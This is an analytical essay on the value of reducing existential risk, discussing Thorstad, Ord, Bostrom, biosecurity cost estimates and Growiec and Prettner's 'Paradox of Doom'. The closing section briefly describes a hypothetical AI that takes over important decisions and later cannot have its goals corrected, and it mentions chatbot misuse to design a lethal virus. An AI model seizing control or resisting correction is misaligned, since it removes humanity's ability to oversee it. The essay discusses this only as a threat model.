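Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives depends on a tiny cut in cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe at any time in the next billion years. That is ten million centuries, so even a small risk per century almost rules out lasting that long. At a risk of one in 100,000 per century, the chance of surviving a billion years is less than one in 10⁴³. It is about one in 22,000 at a risk of one in a million, and 37% at one in ten million. For the chance to reach even one in a hundred million, as Thorstad calculates, the per-century risk has to be close to one in a million. (He prints 1.6 in a million, but the correct figure is 1.8.)

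The pessimists' estimates for this century are about 100,000 times the per-century risk needed to achieve even a reduction in cumulative risk that sounds tiny. Risk would have to fall that far and stay low for ten million centuries, and people alive today control very little of that. Thorstad describes this as a problem of coordination between generations. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, a single century at 10% adds as much risk as 100,000 centuries at the target level. Each generation bears only a tiny part of the harm of extinction, and it cannot punish its successors for being careless.

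In a comment on the forum version of Thorstad's paper, Ord said he liked this part and recalled his proposal of a constitution for humanity, under which every generation would have to stay within its share of a limited budget of risk. But he denied that Bostrom had made a mistake. He argued that the action Bostrom evaluates only has to help humanity through the present, provided there is some chance that the risk later falls for other reasons. The action itself does not have to lower the risk to one in a million. Ord cited the nautilus, a shelled sea creature whose family has survived for about 500 million years, as evidence that risks of around one in a billion per year do occur. He thought a one-in-a-million chance that humanity reaches such a level would be enough for Bostrom's calculation to work.

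A one-in-a-million chance isn't enough for Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ lives. It reduces the expected number of lives to 10¹⁰ and the expected gain from a hundred million lives to a hundred, not much better than the 50 lives at a constant risk of 20%. Ord's own guess at the chance is much higher, and a 10% chance would give an expected gain of ten million lives. His reply is sound in principle, but it works only with a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) far above one in a million, unless the future is much larger than Bostrom's cautious estimate.

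### The price of biosecurity

Thorstad's main example is a much-cited paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They imagine a programme that costs $250 billion and cuts the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of itself. If ten billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next million years, the future holds 10¹⁶ life-years, a life-year being one year of one person's life. The cost per life-year saved is then

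$250 billion ÷ (N × 10¹⁶ × 0.01)

where N is the number of biological extinctions to expect per century without the programme. The two researchers estimated N in three ways, with very different results.

The formula leaves out every other danger. Thorstad splits the total risk r into a biological part b and a remainder, and supposes that r would otherwise stay the same for ever. If the programme cuts b by 1% in every century, it adds

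10¹² × 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

life-years, where 10¹² is the number of life-years in one century. If it cuts b in this century only, which Thorstad considers more realistic, it adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r. The table gives the cost per life-year.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Permanent cut, total risk 20% | One-century cut, total risk 20% | One-century cut, total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
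| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

(Two of these figures correct misprints in Thorstad's tables, which have $5.00 in place of $0.50 and $13 in place of $25.)

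Thorstad compares the cost of saving a life-year with two thresholds. One is the tens of thousands of dollars that many governments will pay, and the other is about $100, which he derives from the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for the best global health programmes. In the original estimate, biosecurity costs less than $100 per life-year on nearly every assumption, but it always costs more if the total risk is 20% and the protection lasts one century.

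Most real programmes would fall somewhere in the wide gap between a permanent cut in risk and a one-century cut. In Murphy's plots in *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling* (2024), a reduction that fades by just 1% per century can lose 80% to 97% of its value.

The largest numbers in the table, though, depend on an odd combination of views, that extinction is very likely in every century and that disease will hardly ever cause it. If Ord's figures of one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in six for total risk held in every century, a one-century programme would cost $125 per life-year, which is far more than 13 cents, far less than $3.1 million, and close to the price of the best global health work.

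The original formula gives the same answers as a one-century cut with a later total risk of 0.01% per century, because that risk implies an expected future of a million years. So the dispute is about whether 0.01% or 20% is the better figure for later centuries. In his comments, Ord defended the million years as the lifespan of a typical species. Even a one in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone make the average longer than that. He thought it more contentious to assume that risk would stay high. Another reader asked him why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

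The remaining "mistake" Thorstad describes is assuming that the Earth or the galaxy will hold as many people as it can support. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman.

### The dialectical flip

Thorstad draws what he calls a dialectical flip from the biosecurity example. High background risk makes it less valuable to reduce any particular danger, so people who stress how great the danger is and opponents who call it small may each have been supporting the other side's conclusion. Ord, who had made much the same point in *The Precipice*, agreed.

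The case that higher risk makes risk reduction less valuable is stronger for a single danger than for existential risk as a whole. A rise in total risk shortens the expected future, but it also leaves more risk to remove, which offsets the loss. There is no such offset when only the background risk rises. For example, a group might work on preventing pandemics when the total risk is 5% per century. If new evidence about nuclear weapons raises the total to 20% in this and every later century, and pandemic risk stays the same, each unit of pandemic risk the group removes is worth a quarter as much as before.

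Nearly all of that loss comes from later centuries. If the evidence concerned only this century, and the later risk stayed at 5%, the group's work would lose about 16% of its value, because humanity's chance of escaping the other dangers would fall from roughly 95% to 80%. A campaigner against pandemics can therefore warn about nuclear war in the coming decades without weakening her own case much, unless she persuades people that the danger of nuclear war will never go away.

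### The chance that the danger passes

Thorstad's critics answered him mostly in forum posts and comments. In May 2025, Mathers asked in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* whether any leading organisation or thinker had published a proper reply. One commenter who knows Thorstad well answered that earlier work had refuted all his important arguments before he made them, but the example given was about a different paper by Thorstad. Another commenter pointed to an old forum comment by Shulman about falling risk.

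The fullest reply to the argument about background risk had appeared a year earlier, in April 2024. It was *Extinction risk and longtermism* by Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations and political theory at the University of Nottingham. He argues that constant discounting for extinction makes sense only for people who are sure that the yearly risk is fixed, and that nobody should be sure of this. Some dangers recur, such as asteroids, but others are one-off. Artificial superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if it doesn't, the risk from it may largely be over. Some suspected dangers may not exist, since it might be impossible to build a superintelligence, for example. And something such as space settlement or a benign superintelligence without rivals might end all the other dangers.

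Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why he hadn't said 0.5% or 50%, he replied that this was his subjective judgement, though he felt fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. He also cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks there is too much uncertainty to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. Anyone who gives survival for that long even a 1% chance must also give some credence to an average risk below one in two million per century.

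Rendall's point about dangers that may not exist supports his case less than his other two points do. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real, that it brings a 20% risk of extinction in every century if it is, and that humanity is safe if it isn't. The chance of surviving 20 centuries is then 51%, compared with 12% at a constant risk of 10%, so he is right that humanity's prospects are better than the average risk implies. But cutting the risk from this danger by 10% for one century is worth only 0.05v, because it gains 0.1v if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. The long futures all occur in the case where the danger isn't real and the precaution is unnecessary. Doubt about whether one danger exists is therefore a reason to work harder on the others.

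Two bloggers generalized the argument about uncertainty in late 2025. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argued that even a 1% credence in extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever the other 99% looks like, unless an equally large bad possibility cancels it. He concluded that it is a mistake to calculate the value of an action from only the most plausible model of the future. Chappell thought Thorstad had done this when he called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism may be a reason to doubt that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important.

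In December the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, supposed that there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and only a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would reach that level before another struck. These assumptions lower the value of preventing the catastrophe by a factor of 100, which is very little compared with estimates of 10⁵² future lives. He added that even a civilisation certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years might first create immense value, for example with large numbers of happy digital minds.

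### Weitzman's argument

In the comments on *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman had supported his forecast with an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman. If people are unsure which discount rate is correct, they should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest rate they consider possible. The same holds for extinction risk. If the per-century risk is constant but equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, the rate to use for the very distant future is close to 0.1% per century.

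| Centuries from now | Chance of survival if the risk is 20% | Chance if it is 0.1% | Average chance | Constant risk with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 11% | 99% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 90% | 45% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 37% | 18% | 0.17% |

After a hundred centuries, the high-risk hypothesis contributes almost nothing to the average chance of survival. By then it has cut that chance roughly in half, and afterwards the chance falls only as fast as it would under a risk of 0.1%. Most of the expected future therefore depends on the lower figure, even for people who consider the higher one just as likely.

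Weitzman's result set off a long dispute among economists. According to a summary quoted by a commenter, Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that a different and equally natural way of averaging over interest rates gives the highest rate instead of the lowest, though most participants now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion. The puzzle does not carry over to extinction, because a person who is unsure about the risk finds the overall chance of survival by averaging the chances under each hypothesis, which is how probabilities combine.

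### When uncertainty changes the answer

Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk, even complete uncertainty, does not restore the astronomical value of reducing that risk by a given fraction this century. By Weitzman's argument, such uncertainty can make the expected future very long and valuable, but the value of an action also depends on how much risk it removes. A relative reduction f is worth f·v whether the risk is 20%, 0.1% or any other level, so it is also worth f·v on average.

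Averaging the risk and the value of survival separately, then multiplying the averages, can greatly overstate the value of reducing risk. With even odds on 20% and 0.1%, the average risk is about 10% and the average value of survival is about 500v. Multiplying these implies that a 1% relative cut in risk is worth 0.5v, but the correct value is 0.01v. The first figure is fifty times too large because high risks and long futures never occur in the same world. Thorstad notes in passing that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula has this fault, since it combines separate estimates of the risk and of the size of the future. Ord found this remark more intriguing than the three mistakes Thorstad formally lists, and wished Thorstad had developed it.

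By contrast, Weitzman's argument works well for a reduction in percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, removing a small fixed amount of it is worth about a hundred times as much as when the risk is certain to be 20%. But as with all such comparisons, this holds only if the same effort would remove as many percentage points in the safe world as in the dangerous one.

A case from the comments on Chappell's post shows the contrast between uncertain risk and falling risk most clearly. A reader named Crisford objected that anyone who takes the time of perils seriously must be absurdly confident about the safety of distant centuries. He then withdrew the objection, because the risk doesn't have to fall very fast. If the risk is one in two this century, one in three in the next, one in four in the one after and so on, the chance of surviving n centuries is 1/(n + 1),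 and the expected number of centuries survived is infinite.

If the risk is instead constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, the chance of surviving n centuries is again exactly 1/(n + 1), and humanity's expected future is again infinite. Yet the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk is completely different in the two cases. Where the risk is falling, the cut makes humanity 10% more likely to reach every later century, so the expected gain is infinite. Where the risk is constant but unknown, the gain is only 0.1v, because the cut removes the most risk in the worlds where humanity has the shortest expected future. The value of reducing risk therefore depends on whether present and later risk are correlated, not only on how long humanity can expect to last.

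So the credence that counts is the credence that risk will fall after this century. Suppose the risk is 20% now and an action cuts it by 10% for this century only. If the later risk stays at 20%, the action is worth 0.1v, and if it drops to 0.01%, the action is worth 200v. With a 10% credence in the drop, the expected gain is 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 20v. Other credences and other levels of later risk give:

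| Credence that risk falls after this century | Falls to 1% | Falls to 0.1% | Falls to 0.01% | Falls to one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1v | 10v | 100v | 10,000v |
| 10% | 0.3v | 2.1v | 20v | 2,000v |
| 1% | 0.12v | 0.3v | 2.1v | 200v |
| 0.1% | 0.10v | 0.12v | 0.3v | 20v |
| One in a million | 0.10v | 0.10v | 0.10v | 0.12v |

Someone who averaged the later risks first would get 18% and value the action at 0.11v, which is almost 200 times too low. Chappell is right to warn against this error. If the risk drops to 0.01%, the hopeful scenario contributes less than constant risk does only if the credence in it is below one in 2,000. The action is worth less if the danger lasts longer. With a 10% credence that the risk falls to 0.01% after five dangerous centuries, it is worth about 8v, and after ten, about 3v.

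The same calculation shows that a more pessimistic view of this century's risk raises the value of reducing it, unless that view also lowers the credence in later safety by at least as large a factor. If two people both give a 10% credence to a later risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expect the present risk to continue, the one who puts the present risk at 2% values a 10% cut at 2.1v, while the one who puts it at 20% values the cut at 20v. Pessimism about the present therefore makes the work almost ten times as valuable. But if the second person is also more pessimistic about the future and lowers the credence to 1%, the value is 2.1v again.

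Uncertainty about later risk makes biosecurity considerably more cost-effective. With a 10% credence that total risk later falls to 0.01%, and a 90% credence that it stays at 20%, the one-century programme costs $1.24 to $5 per life-year on the highest estimates of biological risk. In the table's bottom row, where biological risk is at most 0.014%, it costs $180 to $500 per life-year, which is 200 times cheaper than Thorstad's figure but still above his $100 benchmark.

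### How small the credence may be

Thorstad (2025) answered his critics in a blog post on 26 December, *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He complains that they assign a convenient probability to the time of perils without offering new evidence for it. To show that anyone can make up a scenario with enormous stakes, he invents a "time of carols", in which everybody in the future spends their life tied up and listening to Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because there are so many of them and they exclude one another.

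On the version of the time of perils hypothesis that supports a very high value for reducing existential risk, the risk is startlingly high now, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for a million years or longer. Thorstad does not find it obvious that all of this together deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

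He also warns against repeatedly appealing to small credences. His critics say that a small credence is enough for later safety, then for a huge population, and then for the moral theory that tells people to maximise expected value. Each step multiplies the result by another small number. A 10% credence in later safety reduces the 200v in the example to 20v, and a further 99% discount reduces it to 0.2v. Bentham's Bulldog's argument can withstand far more discounts because it starts from 10⁵² lives, so it depends almost entirely on whether that number deserves any serious credence.

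In the comments, Chappell protested that he had been explaining how expected value works, not arguing for any particular probability. He also rejected the idea that Thorstad's low starting probability should stand until somebody refutes it. Reasonable people disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and Chappell finds it extreme to be nearly certain that the risk will never fall. Mathers, who was less sure that Thorstad was wrong, gave the best reason for treating the two scenarios differently. People want to survive, and probably always will, so they will keep trying to reduce the risk, but nobody is working towards a future of compulsory carols. The time of perils is also a much less specific scenario, since many different histories would fit it.

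Thorstad replied that he keeps his own probabilities out of his academic papers because readers would rightly say he had not given enough support for them. He said most of those readers are more sceptical than he is. A referee of the paper on the three mistakes found its original claim too weak, so Thorstad instead claimed that, on many assumptions, short-term causes do better even in models by leading effective altruists.

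People who think the present risk is high already accept part of Thorstad's package, and the rest describes an outcome that many people would try to bring about. It is hard to see how anyone could know enough about the next thousand years to put the probability of that outcome below one in 2,000. A fall in risk to one in a million that lasts for ten million centuries is much easier to doubt, and the largest numbers in the debate depend on something like that.

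### Letting small probabilities decide

Some people would accept all of these calculations and still refuse to act on them. Ord raised this worry himself in his comments on Thorstad's paper. He wrote that estimates like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's may be right as averages, but that much of their value comes from the extreme tail of the distribution, and there is a decent case against ranking such options by their averages. The worry resembles a common objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

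Whether the objection applies depends on the size of the probability. In the example with a 20v gain, the action removes two percentage points of risk and there is a 10% chance that a safe future follows, so the chance that the action secures such a future is one in 500. People insure against less likely events. For the $250 billion biosecurity programme, with a biological risk of 0.005%, the chance of securing a safe future is one in 20 million.

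Philosophers and mathematicians have suggested several thresholds below which people may ignore a probability. Thorstad lists one in 100,000 from Condorcet, one in a million from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Greaves and MacAskill think that society's chances of affecting the far future are well above any reasonable threshold. They put the chance that a well-spent billion dollars would avert an existential catastrophe from AI at at least one in 100,000, and point out that cyclists wear helmets against a risk of one in a million. Thorstad replies that multiplying by the credence in a time of perils, and in the right moral theory, can easily take the probability below even Monton's threshold. Starting from one in 100,000, however, the product of those credences would have to be below one in 20 billion to fall below Monton's threshold, while a product below one in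 ten would be enough to fall below Borel's.

Ignoring small probabilities also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, people should give up any certain good, however great, for a tiny enough chance of something sufficiently better. Under a timid theory, they are permitted to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under any other theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

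Expected value may also fail to give any answer. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the total value of humanity's future has no defined expectation. People who rely on expected value alone would then have to say that no real option is ever better than any other. Crisford found a mild case of the same problem, an infinite expectation that arises when risk falls only slowly. Bentham's Bulldog runs into a worse case when he gives some credence to infinitely many happy minds. One of his readers objected that if one choice has infinite expected value, then every choice does, because some chance of the infinite outcome remains whatever people do.

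### Where the value comes from

More than 99% of the 20v in the example comes from the scenario to which the person gives only a 10% credence. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* thought this changes the case for reducing existential risk. In the familiar version, dangerous technology threatens a large future population. The version that survives Thorstad's criticism also requires technology that can remove nearly all other risks, and some chance that people will use it well and then multiply. The commenter wrote that this version is less attractive to many funders, and unattractive to anyone who doesn't believe in superintelligence.

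The gain from reducing risk also depends on the safe future being good. If that future had a one in ten chance of being as bad as people hope it will be good, the gain would fall by a fifth, and if the chance were one in two, the gain would disappear. The action must also get humanity into the safe period, not just postpone the catastrophe. One commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* imagines a measure that removes all risk for ten years, after which extinction comes one second later than it otherwise would have. With ten billion people alive, the measure adds a total of 317 years of life, however large the future might have been.

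If most of the value lies in the hopeful scenario, making that scenario more likely can matter more than making this century safer. In the example, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth 20v. Raising the probability of a safe later period from 10% to 11% is worth about 80v, because humanity has an 80% chance of reaching that period, which would be worth about 10,000v.

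## Growiec and Prettner's "Paradox of Doom", 2025

Thorstad, Ord and their critics argue about how much reducing existential risk is worth. Even if it is worth a great deal, people might refuse to pay for it, and the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that believing in the danger makes people more likely to refuse. On their account, people who learn that humanity may soon die out become more impatient, so they invest less in anything that brings later benefits, including preventing extinction. They conclude that a larger threat of extinction gives people less reason to spend money on preventing it.

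Growiec and Prettner released the paper as a preprint and as a working paper of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. In November 2026, Growiec, who teaches at the Warsaw School of Economics, still listed no journal version among his publications. There seem to be no published replies.

### Extinction risk as a source of impatience

The model extends one by the economist Olivier Blanchard, in which people face the same yearly chance of dying, m, at every age. Growiec and Prettner add a constant yearly chance, M, that humanity goes extinct, and leave out all other reasons for discounting.

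A selfish person doesn't care whether she dies alone or with everyone else. She enjoys next year's consumption only if she survives both dangers, so she gives it a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m) compared with this year's.

If births exactly replace deaths, someone who cares about a whole family line gives next year a weight of 1 − M. The individual risk of death, m, cancels out because the line stays the same size, but the risk of extinction, M, remains because nothing replaces an extinct species. A planner who adds up the welfare of a constant population gives the distant future the same yearly weight. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which m still matters somewhat because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes.

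The table gives the weight of a benefit 50 years ahead, assuming m is 1.25% a year, which makes the average life about 80 years.

| | M = 0.1% a year | M = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Family line or planner | 0.95 | 0.61 |

A yearly risk of 0.1% compounds to about 10% per century, and a yearly risk of 1% to about 63%. Going from the lower risk to the higher one reduces the weight in both rows by more than a third.

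Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who care about their descendants should react more strongly to news of a higher extinction risk than to a higher risk of their own death, such as a terminal diagnosis. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the population growth rate is fixed, so births rise whenever deaths do. If m rose and births stayed the same, the family would shrink, and the weight on its future would fall just as quickly as under an equal rise in M.

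They also show that if everybody knew the date of extinction, an individual's yearly discount rate up to that date would be m alone, however near the date was. They conclude that extinction has no effect on the rate. That is true, but the sum of future benefits would still stop at that date, so a pension payable the day after would be worth nothing.

The M in these formulas is what people believe, so it can change quickly, but the effect on their patience may be small. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted the future by an average of 33% a year, and they put the usual rate in models of whole economies at about 5%. Thorstad's illustrative risk of 20% per century is only 0.22% a year. Someone who starts believing in that risk would give a benefit ten years away about 2% less weight.

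### From impatience to prevention

People in the model don't choose how much to spend on prevention, and nothing they do changes M. So Growiec and Prettner derive the impatience mathematically but argue only in words that it weakens prevention. They say that a more impatient society would be harder to persuade to invest in reducing extinction risk. The risk would then stay high, which would keep people impatient and make it even harder to return to a safe path.

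This argument includes only one of the two effects Ng identified for risks people can reduce. A higher M makes the future shorter, but it also leaves more risk to remove. A small extension of the model, which is not in the paper, shows both effects. It assumes that every year of life is equally good and that people can buy a 10% relative cut in M.

For the planner, the future is worth 1/M years, and Thorstad's result holds with years in place of centuries, so cutting this year's risk by a fraction f is worth f years, whatever M is. For the selfish person, the future is worth only 1/(M + m − Mm) years, and the cut helps her only if she doesn't die of something else this year. The table shows what the 10% cut is worth in years of life, for the whole population in the planner's case and for one person in the selfish case.

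| When the cut applies | Planner, M = 0.1% | Planner, M = 1% | Selfish person, M = 0.1% | Selfish person, M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| One year only, 50 years from now | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Every year from now on | 111 | 11 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

For the planner, Growiec and Prettner are right about the permanent cut, which loses nine-tenths of its value when M rises to 1%, and about the project that takes 50 years to work, which loses more than a third. But a precaution that works at once keeps its full value. If the risk were 1% this year and 0.1% in every later year, that precaution would be worth a whole year, ten times as much as before.

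The selfish person values all three cuts more when M is higher. Her own death limits the future she can enjoy, so a higher M shortens that future much less than it shortens the planner's, while the cut removes ten times as much risk. Any other reason for discounting has the same effect. As a rule, a rise in M lowers the value of a small permanent cut only if M is already higher than the rate at which the person discounts for all other reasons. Someone who discounts at 5% a year would have to think the yearly extinction risk was above 5%, or over 99% per century, before a further rise in their estimate made the cut less valuable to them.

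The paradox is therefore a problem for very patient people, who discount for almost nothing except extinction. Most people are less patient than that, so impatience caused by M poorly explains what Growiec and Prettner call humanity's persistent underinvestment in preventing climate change, pandemics and AI disasters. They also write that politicians currently behave as if M were about zero. If so, M cannot be making politicians impatient. At most, the mechanism could explain why convincing politicians of the danger might not help.

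Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to this "self-defeating logic". If people believe that a particular intervention will reduce the risk, they can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time, which makes them more patient again. Their examples are certain lines of safety research and a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities.

This exception covers most of the decisions that matter, because few people would pay for prevention that they expected to fail. The argument is much stronger for the decisions the exception leaves out, which are mainly about long-term spending with other aims, such as education or basic research. A government that expects extinction within decades has less reason to build a railway that will take 50 years to pay for itself.

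Growiec and Prettner also do not think that humanity should spend little on prevention. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), their companion study of AI found that a significant portion of income should go to preventing extinction. They want binding international agreements on carbon prices, AI safety and weapons of mass destruction, partly because such institutions can make collective decisions more farsighted than individual ones.

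### What other causes of death do to willingness to pay

Health economists have studied a similar problem for individuals. They ask what people will pay for a small cut in their chance of dying, and scale the answer up to one life. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $900 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $9 million to save one expected life.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, derived the "why bother" effect from reasonable assumptions about people's attitudes to risk and to the money they leave behind. Other risks of death can substantially lower the amount people will pay to reduce a particular risk when those other risks are large, but hardly at all when they are small. An extinction risk of 0.22% a year is presumably small, so people who believe in it should be willing to pay almost as much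 as they otherwise would to avoid dying of cancer.

The effect also means that success against one danger makes it more worthwhile to fight the others. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can die twice, so people have little reason to spend money on preventing any but the most immediate causes of death. *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions* applies this idea to data on vaccination against tetanus in newborns. A child who escapes tetanus has more to gain from protection against measles, for instance. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (1999), Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin concluded that judging a health programme only by its target disease may seriously underestimate its benefits. The economist Chang later worked out the conditions for this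 effect, and found that when they aren't met, spending against one cause of death may replace spending against another.

All these studies are about *other* causes of death. They support the claim that background risk weakens the case for reducing a particular danger, but provide no evidence on whether a danger becomes less worth reducing as it grows.

*The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, by J.R. DeShazo and Trudy Ann Cameron, covers both questions. They surveyed more than 1,600 people, asking them to choose between programmes that would reduce their risk of various serious illnesses. People wanted a programme against an illness more if they thought they were at higher risk of it, and less if they thought they were at higher risk of other illnesses. Having already had an illness could more than triple demand for preventing its return. The choices were hypothetical, but they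 fit the extended model for the selfish person well, with M as the target and m as the background.

The evidence is mixed. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, cite an earlier questionnaire study in which most people offered more for a reduction in risk when their initial risk was smaller. Their own work is theoretical and concerns the opposite, "dead anyway" effect, in which people who may soon die will pay more because they have less use for their money. In the simplest case, where a person has no insurance and doesn't care what happens to her money after her death, lowering her chance of survival from 99% to 90% raises by a tenth what she will pay for a small cut in risk.

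Breyer and Felder show that the result can reverse for people who want to leave money to their heirs and whose wealth is mostly something they would lose by dying, such as future earnings. For them a dollar may be worth more if they die than if they live. This exception doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no heirs. People who expect that nobody may be around to use their savings might be more willing to spend them on protection that works immediately, so the impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe could even increase funding for it.

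### How people behave when they expect the end

There is some evidence that fear of a global catastrophe makes people less willing to save. Russett and Slemrod (1992), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, found that people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, and that those who feared it more also planned to save less. The link remained after they allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences, though differences the survey didn't measure could still explain it.

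*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) studied a more extreme case, a religious group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. The researchers offered members prizes payable before or after that date, and varied the amounts to see how much money they would give up to act on their belief. The belief seemed sincere and did not change with the amounts offered. The members' situation resembles Growiec and Prettner's case of a known extinction date, except that people could not prevent an end set by God.

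Neither study shows whether fearful people support prevention less, and surveys on that question mostly suggest that they support it more. For *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and people thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority. They evidently believe that a larger risk deserves more effort. This is reasonable for a danger confined to this century, the only period their estimates cover.

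Beliefs about who controls the outcome also matter. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* describes a survey of 1,409 Americans by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. About a third of respondents expected the world to end within their lifetime. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end was near and humans were causing it supported more extreme action against global risks. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support preventive measures.

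One finding fits Growiec and Prettner's prediction better. An article in LatestLY, based on an interview with Billet, reports that people who see no collective future are less likely to support policies that affect the whole community, such as higher taxes to pay for decarbonisation. They may be impatient, as the model predicts, or they may think the taxes won't work. The survey was also correlational, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

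The closest thing to a direct test is a small survey at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about the danger of extinction from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after the talk. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

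Both figures moved in the opposite direction to the paradox, but the test is weak. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Agreeing also required nothing of them. Kestin and Soares do not report whether the people who raised their estimates of the risk were the same people who gave it a higher priority afterward.

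Public warnings about AI have had less visible effects outside the lecture hall. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings since the launch of ChatGPT have increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that people react badly to warnings of existential risk. They may react this way because the warnings make them impatient, but also because they disbelieve the warnings or feel helpless.

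No published experiment seems to have randomly given people higher or lower estimates of extinction risk and then measured how much prevention they would support or pay for. A good experiment would also vary how soon the prevention works and how likely it is to succeed. If higher estimates reduced support only for slow projects, impatience would be the likely cause. If they also reduced support for quick projects, but only among people who doubted the projects would work, hopelessness would be a better explanation.

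## Should people who think AI is very dangerous value reducing that danger less?

Ord attributes more than half of the existential risk in the next hundred years to AI, so the paradox matters more for AI than for any other single danger. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity capable of managing existential risks. This is the most direct way for AI to overturn the conclusion of *High risk, low reward*, but Thorstad sets it aside in a note, saying only that the answer depends on conceptual and empirical questions that are hard to address in one paper. His case against the time of perils is therefore incomplete for anyone who takes Bostrom's suggestion seriously.

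### What people expect after AI

People can agree that AI is very dangerous this century and still disagree completely about the centuries after it.

Some treat AI as a one-off danger. They think that if humanity builds a system more capable than itself and survives, the worst is over. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a danger that people face once, within about ten years. Rendall also thinks the risk from superintelligence may largely end once it has arrived. On this view, later risk comes from other sources, and AI might lower it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, mention vaccines, enforced nuclear disarmament and the settlement of other planets as ways it could do so. They add that AI could equally raise these other risks, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

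Others expect the danger from AI to return. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI that takes over the world's important decisions and at first pursues goals that suit humans. It could still cause a disaster decades later if circumstances change and nobody can correct its goals, or if the side effects of very fast growth build up. They say this delay is their main difference from Jones. Misuse could also recur. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the example of someone using a future chatbot to design an extremely lethal virus whose symptoms take three weeks to appear, and remarks that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. That danger would last as long as such chatbots were widely available, though Jones's calculations treat the risk as a single event.

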